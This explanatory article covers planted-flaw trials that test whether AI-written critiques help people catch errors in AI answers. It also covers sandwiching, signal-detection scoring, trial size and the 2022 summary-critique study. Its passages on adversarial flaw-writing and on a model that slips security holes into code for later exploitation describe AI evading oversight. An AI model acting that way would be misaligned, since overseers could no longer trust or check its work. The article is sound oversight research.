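# Measuring whether AI assistance helps people detect planted errors

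## Why flaws are planted, and how the trial is run

A planted-flaw trial measures whether help from an AI system makes people better at finding mistakes in AI-written answers. Researchers deliberately insert an error into a copy of an answer and record what the error is and where it appears. They then give judges either the original or the altered answer and ask them to decide whether it is flawed and, if so, to find the flaw. Some judges work unassisted, while others get help such as a critique, a written comment that points out a specific problem in the answer. The help is useful if assisted judges find a larger share of the planted flaws without also wrongly rejecting more of the sound answers.

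Interest in such trials comes from the way developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they rate highly. Errors that the raters miss go uncorrected, and training may even reward them. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk given on 26 February 2023, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that models take on harder tasks as AI improves, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. He gave the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. The code may contain many subtle bugs, and people are poor at finding bugs.

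His remedy depends on the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. A programmer who would never have noticed a bug can usually confirm it once someone points out the line and an input that makes the program fail. Leike acknowledged exceptions, some of them in cryptography, but he thought the claim held in many domains, including academic research. If so, a second AI system that points out possible errors could help people check work they otherwise couldn't.

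Researchers call this line of work scalable oversight. In Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike defined it as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to assist human evaluation on difficult tasks. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it by its goal of supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. Both definitions cover methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably check unaided. Candidate methods include models that write critiques, chat assistants that answer a judge's questions, and debates between two models. None of them is sure to help, and *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on two studies of oversight protocols, gives evidence that it is hard to assist judges who already have the output of an AI system that is usually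 right.

Researchers need tasks to test which methods work, and Leike listed three requirements for such a task. It should come from real use. It should be too hard for people to evaluate directly, since otherwise they need no assistance. And somebody must be able to tell a correct judgment from an incorrect one. These requirements conflict because a real task that people cannot evaluate has, almost by definition, no answer key.

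### Outcome tests and sandwiching

Researchers can sometimes get the correct answer from an outcome test, in which they run the code or perform the experiment and compare the result with the judge's opinion. This is the most direct check available, but it covers only questions that an event can settle without too much expense or harm. Leike (2024) described a case where it fails in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk of 20 July 2024. (FAR.AI, the research organisation that published both talks, seems to have swapped their titles.) In this case, a judge must read a long record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent harmed anyone along the way, and nobody would want to settle that question by letting the actions happen.

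Another approach relies on experts to judge the answers. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed to "sandwich" a model between people who are less capable than it at some task and people who are more capable. The researchers look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable group. In one of her examples, people who are fluent in English but barely know French try to get a model to translate as well as one trained by bilingual people. In the version that Bowman and colleagues set out, the experts take no part until the end of each attempt, when they grade what the non-experts achieved. The non-experts are in the same position as future overseers, in that they work with a capable but untrustworthy AI system and have no simple way to confirm any one decision, but unlike future overseers they have experts to catch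 their mistakes.

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, also ran a simplified experiment. People answered multiple-choice questions with and without a chat assistant, a 52-billion-parameter language model that made frequent mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions up to professional level. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test on short stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for a story that ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

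| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People without the assistant | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Assistant alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Weighted vote of four people with the assistant | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People with the assistant scored about ten points higher than the assistant alone, and far higher than people without it. The sample was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task. The researchers had removed a fifth participant from each group who scored far above the others without help (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) and so did not count as a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which someone supervising a model on an open problem could not do. Some participants accepted false claims that the assistant stated confidently.

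The researchers also replaced the experts with the two tests' existing answer keys. This simplification matters more here, because it meant they measured the value of help on questions whose answers somebody already had. The full design avoids this by using live experts, but Leike described its drawbacks to Filan. Experts are sometimes wrong. On a subject like AI alignment, they disagree about a great deal, there are few of them, and their time is expensive. The two groups also need some knowledge in common. When Leike's team gave an assistant to people who could not program and asked them to find problems in code, the participants did not know what questions to ask. In July 2024, Leike added that the supply of better-qualified people must eventually run out.

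Cotra anticipated that limit. In an appendix, she asked what to do once a model is better than every human at a task, and she started from the assumption that techniques that had worked in sandwiching experiments had a good chance of continuing to work. She may be right, but a sandwiching experiment cannot test that assumption because it requires people who are better than the model at the task.

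### The trial step by step

In the February 2023 talk, Leike presented a design that needs neither an outcome nor a panel of experts who can solve the task. He called it an "RCT with perturbed answers". An RCT is a randomised controlled trial, the kind of experiment medical researchers use to test drugs. He credited the idea to William Saunders, whose surname is garbled in the transcript. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had already used a form of it on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), and found that model-written critiques helped people find more flaws.

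The researchers start with a real prompt that a user sent to a system such as ChatGPT, along with the system's answer, so the task is real. They then make the answer worse by adding a planted flaw, an error whose nature and location they record. They could instead fix an existing flaw and use the fixed copy as the better answer in the pair, but adding a flaw is much easier than fixing one.

Either a person or an AI system can write the flaw. Leike leaned towards AI systems, because the flaws must be hard for people to find. He also expected AI-written flaws to look more like the errors AI systems make unprompted. When people write the flaws, the researchers can show the altered answers to other readers and discard every flaw those readers find. Without a filter like this, everyone may catch the flaws unaided, which would leave no room for AI assistance to improve detection.

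Jacob Steinhardt, in the audience, asked how strong a flaw-writing model would have to be. Leike answered that it should match the assistant. If one copy of a model plants the flaw and another copy, trained as an assistant, helps look for it, the assistant ought to know enough to recognise the flaw. If it fails to point the flaw out, the cause is then more likely to be the training or the method of assistance than a lack of ability. Leike acknowledged that this arrangement has a drawback, because an assistant may notice that a text looks edited without understanding the error.

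In the controlled trial, the researchers randomly decide, for each judge and each prompt, whether the judge reads the original or the altered answer and whether the judge has help. The judge isn't told which version it is. The judge then either says whether the answer is flawed or tries to find the flaw, which Leike considered the more precise form of the question. Because help is assigned at random, assisted and unassisted judges face equally hard material on average, so the researchers can attribute a sufficiently large difference in detection to the help. The trial must include originals because otherwise a judge could get a perfect score by calling every answer flawed.

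In an invented example, a user drives 120 km to a building site at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 40 km/h, in a car that uses 8 litres of fuel per 100 km. The user asks about the driving time, the average speed and the fuel. The original answer reads: "The drive out takes 2 hours and the drive back 3 hours. Your average speed is 48 km/h, and the 240 km will use about 19 litres." The researchers change 48 to 50 and note that this is wrong because the average speed is 240 km divided by 5 hours, not the midpoint between 60 and 40. Most trial readers miss the error, so the pair stays in the set. If the researchers had changed 19 litres to 190 instead, the readers would have objected and the researchers would have dropped the pair.

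Three judges receive the altered answer. Anna works unassisted. She checks the two travel times, finds them correct, sees that 50 lies halfway between the two speeds and reports no flaw, which is a miss. Ben has a critique explaining that the car spends more time at the lower speed, so the average must be below 50. He divides 240 by 5, gets 48, marks the answer as flawed and points to the speed, which matches the record. Carla, also unassisted, marks the answer as flawed because a car does not burn fuel at the same rate at 60 km/h as at 40. Her complaint is fair, but it concerns a natural flaw, an error that nobody planted and that is also in the original answer. It helps to ask judges where the flaw is, because with only a yes or a no, the researchers would have counted Carla as a success.

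### What the pair establishes

The fuel figure also shows why the original answer need not be perfect. Suppose the answer has quality *q*, which nobody knows, and the edit lowers it by *d*, so the altered answer has quality *q* − *d*. The researchers don't need to estimate *q*. They only need to be confident that *d* is greater than zero, and for this they can examine a single change and why it does harm, which is far less work than grading the whole answer. Leike made this argument to Filan, who pressed him on whether an AI system might also mislead people about the harm. Leike then withdrew the phrase "ground truth" as too strong, but kept his claim that researchers can become very confident in the label without making the flaw any easier for a judge to find.

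The label therefore shows only that the altered answer is worse than its original, which may itself be bad. A judge who sees just one version has to decide whether it is flawed at all, so a judge who rejects a poor original may be right.

Making sure that an edit does harm also takes considerable work. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used language models to plant flaws in experiment proposals reconstructed from published machine learning papers. They built 1,858 pairs of original and edited proposals and used them to test AI models, not people assisted by AI. The proposals had a median length of about 1,050 words, and half of the edits changed no more than 2.0% of the text. Automatic checks removed a pair if the edit matched another experiment in the same paper, if it made no difference to the experiment a researcher would run, if a reader could not detect the flaw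 from the text provided, or if odd wording gave the edit away. People with graduate-level training in machine learning then reviewed a sample, and from their verdicts the team estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). For most of the pairs they did not accept, reviewers agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it made the experiment clearly worse. They saw a legitimate alternative, a trade-off, or a concern whose weight depended on assumptions that the proposal left open.

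The same review suggests that filtering out easy flaws is likely to raise the share of wrong labels, because some planted flaws are hard to find only because they aren't flaws. Reviewers upheld 93% of pairs where at least two of three leading models had consistently picked the original, but only 66% (52 of 79) where all three had failed to do so. Researchers who filter for difficulty therefore have more reason to check the remaining pairs by hand.

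Judges normally see only one version because an overseer in practice has only one. Leike expected the task to be quite easy for anyone who could compare the two versions, since the difference between them shows where the flaw is. Ebadian and colleagues tested AI judges on 1,000 pairs of proposals. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse when it scored the two proposals separately than when it compared them directly. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5, reached 68.8% when it scored them separately, against 50% for guessing. The order of presentation also distorts side-by-side comparison. The older Opus 4.6 picked the original about 66% of the time, but it did so in both orders for only 43% of the pairs.

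By July 2024 Leike had left OpenAI, and he restated the design under the shorter name "tampers", in line with OpenAI's term for altering answers. He applied it to records of an AI agent's actions as well as to written answers. He cautioned that the results depend heavily on what kinds of flaw the tampers contain, and that it is difficult to make those flaws natural. He proposed following this with adversarial evaluation, in which researchers train a model to get flaws past the oversight and to make them as subtle and severe as possible. Adversarial training searches for the errors that a judge and an assistant together are most likely to miss, rather than sampling those that a person or model happened to write. It therefore comes closer to a danger Leike described in the same talk, a capable model that slips small security holes into its work and exploits them later.

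## How detection is scored and compared

In a planted-flaw trial, researchers count how many of the altered answers and how many of the originals the judges flag as flawed. The detection rate is the share of planted flaws that judges find, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that they flag. We assume for now that the originals are sound and that flagging an altered answer counts as finding its flaw.

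Researchers need both rates because judges can raise the first just by flagging more answers, without getting better at the task. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of hypnosis, which sometimes improves recall but also leads people to report more memories of things that never happened. Hypnosis may sharpen memory, or it may only make people more willing to report memories they are unsure of. Similarly, an AI-written critique may help a judge see an error, or it may only make the judge more suspicious.

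### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory offers a way to tell these effects apart. It assumes that each answer arouses some degree of suspicion in the judge. Flawed answers arouse more on average, but the amount varies, so some sound answers look worse than some flawed ones. The judge flags every answer that arouses more suspicion than a certain threshold, which the theory calls the criterion. In the standard model, suspicion follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for both kinds of answer, and the two distributions have the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between their averages in standard deviations:

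d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28. A judge with a d′ of 0 cannot tell flawed answers from sound ones.

Suppose unassisted judges catch 30% of planted flaws and flag 10% of sound answers. Two other groups, A and B, get different kinds of AI help, and both catch 50% of the flaws. Group A still flags 10% of sound answers, while group B flags 30%.

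| | Unassisted | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Correct verdicts if half the answers are flawed | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.76 | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| Criterion c | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Expected share correct side by side | 70% | 82% | 64% |

Detection rises by 20 points in both groups, but under the standard model group A has become better at telling flawed from sound answers and group B has become worse. If the unassisted judges had lowered their threshold until they flagged 30% of sound answers, as group B did with help, they would have caught about 59% of the flaws, which is more than group B caught. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015) illustrate the effect of the threshold alone in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* by combining one level of sensitivity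 with false-alarm rates of 2.5%, 10% and 40%. For judges with a d′ of 0.76, those false-alarm rates correspond to detection rates of about 11%, 30% and 69%.

The criterion has its own measure, c, which is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages:

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means the judge is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means the judge flags readily. Group A's c is lower than the unassisted judges', even though both groups flag the same share of sound answers, because the help has made flawed answers look more suspicious. This moves the midpoint up while the threshold stays where it was. A lower c therefore does not necessarily mean judges are more willing to flag sound work, and researchers should read it together with the false-alarm rate.

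Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, depends on both sensitivity and the criterion. In the table it is 60% for both the unassisted judges and group B, although their d′ differs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in a trial where all the judges were language models. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The researchers varied how thoroughly the recommending assistant claimed to have checked its work. In the condition where restaurant reviews did not identify the restaurant they described, accuracy fell from 80% when the assistant gave no account of its checking to 70% when it gave the most elaborate one. Detection stayed at 99% or above, but false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. Accuracy fell because the models rejected more correct recommendations, but someone who saw only the accuracy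 figures might have concluded that they had become worse at spotting errors and replaced them with more capable models.

Chen and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the criterion, because d′ did not fall (it went from 2.42 to 2.68). This evidence is weaker than it looks, since the d′ estimate depends partly on the size of the trial. When judges catch every flaw, z is infinite and d′ has no usable value. The researchers therefore applied a standard correction, described by Stanislaw and Todorov, which adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of answers before calculating each rate. With about 285 flawed recommendations at each level, the correction turns perfect detection into 99.8%. A larger trial with no misses would have produced a higher d′ from equally good judges. The same problem arises in trials with people if each judge sees only a few answers. A judge who catches ten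 flaws out of ten gets a corrected rate of 95%, which reflects the size of the test as much as the judge's ability.

### When the spreads differ

The standard model also assumes that suspicion varies as much for flawed answers as for sound ones. Planted flaws may violate this assumption because some are obvious and others almost invisible. According to *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, the assumption often fails in laboratory detection tasks, where responses vary more when there is something to detect.

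Airport baggage screening closely resembles the search for planted errors. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) showed 31 professional screeners 128 X-ray images of bags, half of them with a prohibited item added by software. When the researchers told screeners to flag more readily, d′ fell, although it should have stayed the same because the instruction did not change what the screeners could see. In a second experiment, 124 screeners also rated their confidence in each verdict. Each confidence level can serve as a separate threshold, so the ratings yield several pairs of detection and false-alarm rates instead of one. From these pairs, the researchers estimated that the spread for harmless bags was on average only 0.54 times the spread for bags with a prohibited item.

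They recommend a second measure, d_a, which allows for a ratio *s* between the spread for sound items and the spread for flawed ones:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [z(detection rate) − *s* × z(false-alarm rate)]

If *s* is 1, this is d′. If *s* is 0.5, the values for the worked example become 0.15 for the unassisted judges, 0.81 for group A and 0.33 for group B. Group A still does best, but group B now beats the unassisted judges. Whether B's help did harm therefore depends on the assumed value of *s*, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers cannot test that assumption with only yes-or-no verdicts. Group A's advantage does not depend on *s*, because A caught more flaws with no more false alarms.

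A slope of 0.5 may be too extreme for these judges. Sterchi and colleagues warn that *s* probably moves towards 1 when people find targets very hard to recognise, and a d′ below 1 suggests that they do here. They advise looking first at the two rates. Researchers need to estimate sensitivity only if both rates have risen or both have fallen, and should then calculate it with *s* at 0.5 and again at 1. If the two results disagree, as they do for group B, the judges' confidence ratings could help decide between them.

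### Judging two answers side by side

Researchers can avoid much of the trouble with thresholds by showing the judge both answers and asking which one is sound. The judge then picks the answer that arouses less suspicion and no longer has to decide how much suspicion is too much. Under the standard model, the expected share of correct choices is

Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The √2 comes from the comparison. The difference between two independent impressions has an average of d′, and its standard deviation is √2 times that of a single impression. The judge chooses correctly whenever the altered answer arouses more suspicion than the original. For the worked example, this gives about 70% for the unassisted judges, 82% for group A and 64% for group B.

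Comparing two answers side by side is easier than judging one, even if the judge is equally perceptive in both tasks. When half the answers are flawed, an unassisted judge with a d′ of 0.76 and the best possible threshold would judge about 65% of single answers correctly, against 70% of side-by-side pairs. Leike also expected the difference between the two versions to show where the flaw is. The formula leaves out this advantage, so the gap is likely to be wider with real pairs.

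Perception researchers often accept an artificial comparison to remove the influence of the threshold. Lesmes and colleagues report that most laboratories prefer it, even though estimates from yes-or-no tasks vary only 25–50% as much with the same number of trials. Researchers studying oversight also want to know the threshold, because an overseer has to decide whether to accept a single answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tried a comparison task in their 2022 work on summaries and abandoned it. A comparison can still show whether help carries useful information, if researchers randomise which answer comes first and do not treat the result as the detection rate an overseer would achieve.

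### Naming the planted flaw

A judge can flag a flawed answer without noticing what is wrong with it. Someone who flags 30% of all answers at random will flag about 30% of those with planted flaws. Their false-alarm rate will also be about 30% and their d′ about 0, which reveals the guessing but not which correct flags were luck. Researchers can identify those by asking the judge to describe or mark the flaw. Chen and colleagues checked whether each model that rejected a flawed recommendation also named the requirement that the recommendation broke, and in 98.1% of cases it did. Without this check, near-perfect detection would have meant little for the models that also rejected most of the correct recommendations.

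It is best to report judges' verdicts separately from their descriptions of the flaws. The formula for d′ assumes that a judge applies the same threshold to altered and original answers. Researchers break this assumption if they credit a flag on an altered answer only when the judge names the planted flaw, but count every flag on an original as a false alarm. A judge who flags 30% of answers at random would then have almost no detections and 30% false alarms, which gives a strongly negative d′ when the true value is 0. Researchers can instead calculate d′ from the verdicts alone and report beside it the share of planted flaws that judges correctly identified. They should also limit how many problems a judge may list, or count the incorrect ones. Otherwise, a judge could copy every complaint from a long critique and get credit because one happens to match.

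In the driving-times example, Carla missed the planted error but correctly objected to the fuel estimate. Her flag is best scored in a third category, for correct complaints about something else, and should count neither as a planted flaw found nor as a false alarm. Someone competent has to confirm such complaints, preferably without knowing whether the judge had help, because help may make a weak complaint sound more convincing.

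Her complaint also means that the original answer is itself flawed. Judges who flag it for that reason are right, and the researchers should remove it from the false-alarm calculation for every judge who saw it. Removing only the flags, while keeping the verdicts of judges who passed it, would make the false-alarm rate look lower than it is. Checking complaints requires some of the expertise that planted flaws were meant to make unnecessary. If nobody can settle whether a complaint is correct, the researchers can calculate the false-alarm rate with and without the disputed answers and check whether their conclusion holds in both cases.

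### Assigning the help

In Leike's design, the same person judges some answers with help and some without. The alternative is to assign each judge to one condition for the whole trial. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials, most of them in medicine, of people who made decisions with the help of an algorithm. Researchers randomised people in 189 of these trials and individual decisions in 52.

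Randomising by answer makes good use of a small number of judges. Some people are much better than others at finding errors, but these differences largely cancel out if everyone works in both conditions. No judge should see both members of a pair, since remembering the original would give away the flaw. The larger problem is carry-over. A judge who has read twenty critiques may have learned what kinds of error to look for and do better on the next unassisted answer, which would make the trial understate the benefit of help. Another judge may have come to rely on critiques and read less carefully without one, which would make the trial overstate the benefit.

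Wang and Baiocchi separate several effects that a simple comparison combines. The immediate effect compares judges getting help for the first time with judges who have never had it. The habituation effect compares judges who have had help all along with judges getting it for the first time at the same point in the trial. The sum of these two effects is the effect of making help permanently available, which is usually what a developer wants to know. The skilling effect compares judges who had help and then lost it with judges who never had it, and is negative if help left them worse at working alone. All 274 trials gave some people help more than once, but only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lingered after the help stopped.

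The resulting bias can be large enough to matter. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's mathematical models, people follow an algorithm's recommendation more often the more they have used it. For example, the algorithm might be right 80% of the time, and full exposure might raise agreement with it by 20 percentage points. A long trial that provides the algorithm for a random half of the decisions would then understate the effect of permanent help on accuracy by 6 points, because people who get help half the time develop only half as strong a habit of following the algorithm. The bias changes direction if the algorithm is wrong more often than right, which could happen in a planted-flaw trial if the researchers have selected flaws that are hard for both people and the AI system. The model covers a fixed algorithm that recommends one decision, so the figures do not transfer directly to critiques or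 chat assistants, but the same cause of bias applies to them.

Their proposed remedy is a "stepped double wedge" design. Some judges always have help, some never do, some start without it and gain it at different points, and the rest start with it and lose it at different points. This allows unbiased estimates of all the effects but requires many people. In their simulations of growing reliance, the design needed more than about 175 people to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising by decision when full exposure raised agreement by 20 points, and more than about 3,700 when it raised agreement by 5. The median trial in their review had 89. For most planted-flaw trials, randomising by judge is therefore the more realistic way to keep help from affecting the unassisted results. Researchers can also record the order of the answers, compare early with late ones, and withdraw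 help from some assisted judges near the end. Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answers along the way, but researchers should avoid this unless overseers would get similar feedback in practice.

Time limits affect comparisons between assisted and unassisted judges. Under a short limit, reading a critique leaves less time for the answer itself. A short limit can also create the difficulty that the help then relieves. Without the five-minute limit in Bowman and colleagues' reading test, some participants would probably not have needed the assistant. With no limit, assisted judges may do better only because they spend longer on the task. If researchers record the time spent, they can compare help with other uses of that time, such as adding a second reader. In the worked example, two unassisted judges who flag an answer whenever either objects would catch 51% of the flaws with 19% false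 alarms if their errors were independent. Group A's help is better than adding this second reader because it achieves the same detection with about half the false alarms.

### How many judgments a trial needs

Small trials can easily miss a real improvement. To distinguish a detection rate of 30% from one of 50%, researchers need roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

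independent judgments of altered answers in each arm. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that a trial of this size would detect the difference in four cases out of five.

Judgments by the same person are not independent, since a careful reader tends to do well on every answer. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between judges. If each judge in an arm gives *m* judgments, the required number of judgments is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ. With ten judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and the requirement rises to about 170 judgments per arm, or 17 to 18 judges. This applies when researchers assign each judge to one condition. If judges work in both, their differences in skill partly cancel out and the trial can be smaller.

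These numbers cover only the detection rate. The trial also needs originals, and a sample large enough to show a gain in detection may be too small to show a rise in false alarms. With 90 independent judgments of originals in each arm, a trial would miss a rise in false alarms from 10% to 20% about half the time. Showing that sensitivity has improved takes even more data. Under the standard model, researchers need about 260 independent judgments of altered answers and another 260 of originals in each arm to distinguish a d′ of 0.76 from one of 1.28. A report that detection rose significantly while false alarms "did not change significantly" may therefore come from a trial too small to distinguish group A from group B.

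Judgments of the same answer are related too, because some flaws are easier for everyone to find. A hundred people who all judge the same five altered answers provide good evidence about those five flaws but little about flaws in general. Chen and colleagues had 4,551 judgments but only 19 tasks, so they clustered their analysis by task. Labelling each review with its restaurant multiplied the odds of wrongly rejecting a correct recommendation by 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.67). Despite the thousands of judgments, the true reduction in the odds could have been anything from a third to more than four fifths. To learn how help works on a wide range of flaws, researchers usually gain more from adding answers than from asking more people about the same ones.

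### When flaws are rare

Trials often make half of the answers flawed, which is efficient but may be far from the proportion an overseer meets. The proportion of flawed answers, or prevalence, determines how far one can trust a flag. If the prevalence is *p*, then

share of flags that are right = *p* × detection rate / [*p* × detection rate + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate]

Group A has a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If half the answers are flawed, 83% of its flags are correct. If 2% are flawed, only 9% are correct. Among 1,000 answers, the judges would then catch 10 of the 20 flawed ones but also flag 98 of the 980 sound ones. Their ability is the same in both cases, but sound answers are so common in the second that even a modest false-alarm rate produces most of the flags.

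This calculation holds the two rates constant, but people tend to change their threshold when flaws become rare. Sterchi and colleagues cite experiments with X-ray images of baggage in which both detection and false alarms fell when fewer bags contained a prohibited item. Judges' expectations of the model can have a similar effect. Changing the threshold can be sensible for someone who wants to be right as often as possible. Lecture slides from NYU show that the threshold that yields the most correct verdicts becomes stricter as flaws become rarer. With group A's sensitivity and a prevalence of 2%, a judge who used this threshold would give correct verdicts on about 98% of answers but catch fewer than 1% of the flaws.

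The most accurate threshold is therefore a poor choice if a missed flaw does much more harm than a false alarm. Chen and colleagues suggest weighing the two harms directly. In their trial, where half the recommendations were flawed, the elaborate accounts cut the miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised the false-alarm rate by 21 percentage points, which would be worthwhile only if a miss did about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. The trade-off is much worse when flaws are rare. At a prevalence of 2%, group B would catch four more flawed answers per thousand than the unassisted judges but would wrongly flag 196 more sound ones, or 49 for each additional flaw caught.

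## Summaries written to mislead

In June 2022, eight months before Leike presented the general design, OpenAI tested whether AI assistance helps people find planted flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked people to criticise short summaries, some of which writers had deliberately made wrong. People who saw critiques from a language model found 45% of the planted flaws, compared with 27% for people who worked alone.

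Each task consisted of a text, a question about one aspect of it, such as what a story says about a character or what duties a ministry has, and an answer of up to a paragraph. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles, mostly news. For this experiment the researchers chose passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words) because they expected help to make more difference on longer texts.

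Every question had three answers. A contractor wrote an honest answer and a misleading one, and OpenAI's best model wrote the third. Each answer went to one judge with help and another without, which makes six conditions. The six judges were also contractors, and the researchers made sure none of them had seen the text before.

The judges listed as many different critiques as they could think of, graded the severity of each, and rated the answer from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect. They did not have to decide whether the answer was flawed. They had no time limit, but were told to read only as much of the text as they needed.

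Assisted judges also saw up to eight critiques from the model that had written the third answer. The researchers made the model produce critiques even when an answer was perfect. They removed duplicates and sorted the rest by a helpfulness score, which judges could see. The score was the model's estimate of how likely a person was to find the critique valid and helpful. A "use" button copied a critique into the judge's list, where the judge could edit it.

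### How the writers planted the flaws

The researchers asked for misleading answers that were clearly and severely wrong, but whose flaws would take readers a long time to spot. A writer could contradict a hard-to-find part of the text or leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook. The writer then recorded the "intended critique" that a successful judge should make, usually one per answer, to serve as the answer key.

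Ten published samples show how much the flaws varied. In an answer about Azerbaijan's government, the writer changed "police service" to "judges", which linked the interior ministry to judges without support from the text. The unassisted judge complained only that the answer left out other duties, while the assisted judge used a model-written critique that identified the error. In an answer about the Isle of Man Treasury, the writer left out that the division had almost 50 responsibilities, and neither judge noticed.

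Some misleading answers discarded the honest answer instead of editing it. One replaced a long account of how a man was found dead with a single sentence saying that he was in the woods to urinate. Two of the ten were blank. Blank was the correct answer when a text did not cover the topic, so these two amounted to a false claim that the text contained nothing on the topic. This flaw is still easy to find, and the trial readers in Leike's later design would probably have filtered it out.

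### What changed with help

The detection rates, 27% without help and 45% with it, each have a standard error of 5 points. If the two groups are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gain runs from about 4 to 32 points. Help probably improved detection, but the interval includes both a slight improvement and a doubling of the detection rate. Standard errors of this size correspond to only 80 to 100 independent judgments per group. The researchers also described the result as finding the intended critiques 50% more often, although the increase from 27% to 45% is about 67%.

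Assisted judges also listed about 50% more critiques on ordinary answers, but that result is harder to interpret. People who see eight suggestions may accept some bad ones, and the researchers had no independent way to tell a valid critique of a poor answer from a misleading critique of a good one. The intended critiques avoided this problem because the writers had decided in advance what was wrong.

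The writers also checked whether the judges' other critiques of the misleading answers were valid. They accepted 71% of the critiques from assisted judges and 73% from unassisted judges. With assistance, the number of valid critiques per answer rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per answer, and that total critiques rose from about 0.85 to 1.35. Both groups therefore found roughly one planted flaw for every three critiques they wrote.

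AI help seems to have made the judges' lists longer without making the average critique any better. This is still a benefit, because the unassisted judges were also trying to list everything they could. Most of the measurable benefit was in finding the intended flaws. Valid critiques that the writer had not anticipated rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 per answer, well within the margin of error. Across all three kinds of answer, minor critiques and complaints about missing information increased the most, while major and critical critiques increased less.

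Assisted judges did not take appreciably longer, apart from the time they spent writing more critiques. Each additional critique went with about one extra minute. In an earlier trial, the researchers had compared different amounts of help:

| | Minutes per answer | Critiques per answer |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
| Four model critiques | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.07 |
| Eight model critiques | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.08 |

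Eight critiques raised the number of flaws judges found by almost twice as much as four did, and took little or no extra time. Adding supporting quotations from the text to each critique did not help judges find more flaws, but it saved them a little under a minute. Highlighting the longest strings of words that a critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

### No false-alarm rate

The experiment did not measure how often judges criticised answers known to be sound. On the model's answers, unassisted judges found something to criticise 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6, while assisted judges found something 78% of the time and gave an average of 4.9. This difference could mean that assisted judges saw more of the flaws, if most of the answers were flawed, or that the help produced false alarms, if most were sound.

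The honest human answers were an uncertain control group because nobody had established that they were sound. The honest answer about Azerbaijan attributed a duty to the Prosecutor's Office that was not in the text, and an unassisted judge objected. Summaries also leave things out by design, so a critic can almost always name an omission. In one sample, the honest answer described asynchronous programming in a single sentence as one of the methods Python uses to run several tasks at once. The unassisted judge gave it 7 out of 7. The assisted judge used a model critique that the definition was not full enough, marked the omission as major and gave the answer a 5. Whether this was a real flaw or a false alarm depends on how much detail the question required.

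Asking for the intended critique partly protects against indiscriminate complaints, but it does not measure how often a judge would reject good work. Without that rate, nobody can calculate d′ for either group.

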